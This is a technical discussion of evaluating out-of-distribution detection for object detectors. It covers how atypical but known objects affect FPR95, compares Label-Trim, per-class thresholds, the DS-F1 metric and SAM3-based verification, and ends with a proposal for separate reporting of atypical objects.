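Bashari and colleagues also prove a bound for Label-Trim. If m is at most α(n + 1), and any outliers left in the set still tend to score high, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by no more than 1/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of inliers. With the 17,155 ID detections on PASCAL-VOC and α at 5%, that allows 857 labels, which cover essentially the whole tail beyond the usual threshold. At ten seconds a box, one person could label them in under two and a half hours. BDD100K would take about 29 hours. Wu and colleagues note that labelling every prediction by hand would be impractical, but Label-Trim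 needs labels only for the tail. Each score has its own tail, so comparing seven scores takes more labels. The proof also assumes that objects are independent, and boxes from the same image are not.

The box-plot rule used for the published results with and without outliers is closer to Naive-Trim, since it deletes outlying boxes regardless of what they contain. A camel that the detector labels a horse can be removed because it was never one of the known objects that the 95% refers to. But if the 95% is meant to refer to all birds, an unusual bird must be kept. Labellers therefore need the dataset's own class definitions. If they counted penguins as unknown objects, as Wu and colleagues do, they would delete real birds, which is the mistake Label-Trim is meant to avoid.

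How evaluations should treat background patches is less clear. These patches contain no known object, so an evaluation of objects can leave them out, but a deployed out-of-distribution check will still receive them. It is easy to report how many there were.

### Is it useful to flag a strange bird?

One could also argue that the check is right to flag the bird as a warning that its label may be wrong, since classifiers are less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that misclassified CIFAR-10 images and images of unknown classes gave similar error curves as the threshold varied. It suggests using the misclassified images to choose the OOD threshold, which requires no examples of unknown classes.

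But if the flag means that an object belongs to no known class, flagging a penguin replaces a correct label with a false one. Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ from most others, from OOD detection, which asks whether an input comes from a different distribution. Flagging a penguin is therefore correct in anomaly detection but a false positive in OOD detection.

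The solution is to give the system separate outputs for "unknown class" and "uncertain prediction". An unusual bird could then keep its label but be flagged as uncertain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues show that a system can use atypicality without rejecting any inputs. They correct a classifier's confidence according to how atypical the input is, which improved a skin-lesion classifier's performance across skin-tone groups without using skin-tone labels. A similar correction for the penguin would keep the label "bird" but lower its confidence.

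Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate the two outputs together, for image classifiers. Their system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score and a separate confidence score both pass their thresholds. They then compute

precision = correctly classified known images accepted / all images accepted

recall = correctly classified known images accepted / all known images

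The measure, DS-F1, is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall that any pair of thresholds achieves. Under these definitions, accepting a strange bird with the right label raises both. Accepting one with the wrong label lowers precision and cannot raise recall. Rejecting a strange bird therefore improves the score only when its label is wrong, which seems the right way to treat the argument for flagging.

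The measured gains are small. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and MSP as the confidence score, adding the best OOD score raised DS-F1 from 67.42 to 67.67 on unknown classes similar to the known ones, and from 57.03 to 59.16 on more distant ones. Adding a second score can't lower the best achievable DS-F1, because the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold.

In a stricter test, the thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set and then applied to handwritten digits. The two scores together reached 26.0, compared with 24.4 for the confidence score alone and 24.9 for the OOD score alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 31.9, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

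DS-F1 would also need adjustment for object detection. Unlike FPR95, it depends on how many known and unknown objects the test contains. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset and MS-COCO as the OOD dataset, accepting all 1,216 OOD detections would lower precision by only about seven points, because there are 17,155 ID detections.

### A separate threshold for each class

If most of the atypical objects are birds, a separate threshold for birds would keep them from affecting the threshold for cars and bottles. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on image classifiers in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using one threshold for each predicted class. In the table, "missed" is the average share of unknown images accepted as known, and the kNN score measures distances between logits.

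| Known classes | Score | Lowest class recall, one threshold | Lowest class recall, class thresholds | Missed, one threshold | Missed, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | kNN | 88.4% | 94.9% | 35% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | kNN | 72.3% | 93.9% | 77% | 71% |
| 43 German traffic signs | kNN | 32.5% | 93.3% | 49% | 61% |
| 43 German traffic signs | Maximum logit | 75.9% | 93.3% | 33% | 35% |
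| ImageNet | Maximum logit | 72.9% | 90.0% | 57% | 65% |

With one threshold for all classes, the kNN check rejects two thirds of the images in the worst traffic-sign class while keeping 95% overall. Setting a threshold for each class evens this out, but the check then usually misses more unknown images. The recalls with class thresholds probably look better than they would on new images, because Guarrera and colleagues almost certainly measured them on the same images they used to set the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, these recalls differ between classes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, whereas with about 1,000 new images per class they would vary by about 0.7 points.

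The bell-curve example shows how class thresholds would affect atypical birds. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 ID detections are birds, including all 50 atypical objects, and that the detector classifies 20% of unknown objects as birds.

| | One threshold | Class thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for birds | 2.62 | 4.84 |
| Threshold for other classes | 2.62 | 1.64 |
| Typical objects flagged | 4 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
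| Strange birds flagged | 46 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Unknown objects called "bird" and accepted | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Unknown objects called something else and accepted | 73% | 36% |
| FPR95 | 73% | 49% |

The total number of false alarms stays the same, but they now affect ordinary cars and bottles instead of atypical birds. FPR95 falls by 24 points. However, the out-of-distribution check no longer works for anything the detector calls a bird, so a bat mistaken for a bird would always pass as in-distribution.

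This works only because the detector outputs a class for each box, just as it outputs the size and border contact that PLUM uses. As Lee and colleagues point out, the detector doesn't output how far a box is from fitting its object, so a test cannot set a threshold for each degree of misfit and instead needs a score that misfit doesn't affect. Strangeness presents the same problem, since no detector outputs whether a bird is a strange one.

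A system could use feature distances to group objects by how atypical they seem. But unknown objects also have large distances, so they would be grouped with the atypical birds, and a threshold high enough to accept 95% of those birds would also accept most of the unknown objects. Class thresholds have a related weakness, because an atypical bird that the detector labels an aeroplane is judged by the aeroplane threshold.

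Guarrera and colleagues also warn that a class with very few examples cannot have a meaningful threshold of its own. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a conformal test needs at least 19 reference boxes to flag anything, and many more for the threshold to be stable. Rare classes, where one might expect the detector to do worst, would therefore get the least reliable thresholds.

### Asking a second model

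A second model can replace the score. SAM3-O2D2, for example, accepts a box only if SAM3 also finds the predicted class there. Because SAM3 learned a broad range of objects in its own training, a bird that is atypical for the detector may be typical for SAM3.

Görnhardt and colleagues report much lower error rates than those of RONIN, the best earlier method that needs no training on the known classes. RONIN uses an image generator to redraw the object as a member of the predicted class, then compares the result with the original.

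| Known classes | Unknown objects from | FPR95, RONIN | FPR95, SAM3-O2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 25.36% | 6.56% |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 18.91% | 16.52% |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 26.03% | 4.55% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 23.33% | 5.00% |

They also examined the 5% of ID detections that were rejected on PASCAL-VOC. Detector errors, such as wrong classes and boxes with no object in them, made up 4.73 of the 5 percentage points, and the other 0.27 were real, correctly labelled objects that SAM3 failed to confirm. For this check, atypical objects are therefore almost absent from the tail, and removing them would hardly change FPR95. The evidence is thin, because the test used 400 images and 0.27% of their detections is only a handful of objects. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown for the distance scores, though one would answer most of the questions about their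 tails.

One of the unconfirmed objects was a real chair that SAM3 missed. Görnhardt and colleagues attribute this to the object being closer to an armchair. This is a new kind of atypicality, in which the object fits the dataset's class but not the everyday word for it. A unicycle that PASCAL-VOC counts as a bicycle could fail in the same way. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest adding descriptive adjectives to the prompts. Naming subtypes in the prompts might also help, but only for subtypes someone has thought of beforehand.

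The opposite error also occurs, as when the detector labelled a pineapple as a potted plant and SAM3 gave it the same label. FPR95 against MS-COCO was 21.74% for small objects and 3.72% for large ones. It was 16.19% in a harder test where known and unknown objects appear in the same images. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, which may be too slow for a car.

### What to report

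A benchmark can judge atypical objects separately instead of choosing between removing and keeping them. When Wu and colleagues test whether fine-tuning harms the detector, they measure its accuracy separately on two kinds of hard objects, small ones and heavily occluded ones. They find no noticeable loss, though accuracy on those objects was already low. An OOD evaluation could similarly report a separate result for atypical objects.

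The table below compares two invented checks on 10,200 boxes from ID images. Annotators label the high-scoring boxes of both checks and delete 200 that contain no known object. They judge 500 of the remaining 10,000 to be atypical. Check A comes from the bell-curve example. Check B separates typical from unknown objects slightly less well, since its scores for unknown objects centre on 1.8 instead of 2, but its scores for atypical objects centre on 1 instead of 4.

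| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, all known objects | 73% | 48% |
| FPR95, typical objects only | 36% | 44% |
| Recall on atypical objects, threshold set on all known objects | 8% | 77% |
| Recall on all known objects, threshold set on typical ones | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Boxes deleted because they contain no known object | 200 of 10,200 | 200 of 10,200 |
| Known objects set aside as atypical | 500 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
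| Rule for setting objects aside | Two people compare each object with random training examples of its class, without seeing any OOD score | Same |

Check A would look better in a paper that reported only typical objects, and check B would look better in one that reported only the full set. Reporting all the rows lets readers choose the check that suits their use. A team that sends flagged boxes to a human reviewer might accept A's false alarms on atypical objects because it catches more unknown ones. A's 8% recall would be too low for a car that has to recognise unusual pedestrians.

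The rule for setting objects aside should not use either check's score, because that would remove the objects that check handles worst. Judging 10,000 boxes by eye is a lot of work, so a team might pick candidates using feature distances from an unrelated network that none of the tested checks uses, or it could judge a random sample. Recall measured on 500 atypical objects has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. With 50 objects it could be as much as 7, which is still small enough to tell these two checks apart.
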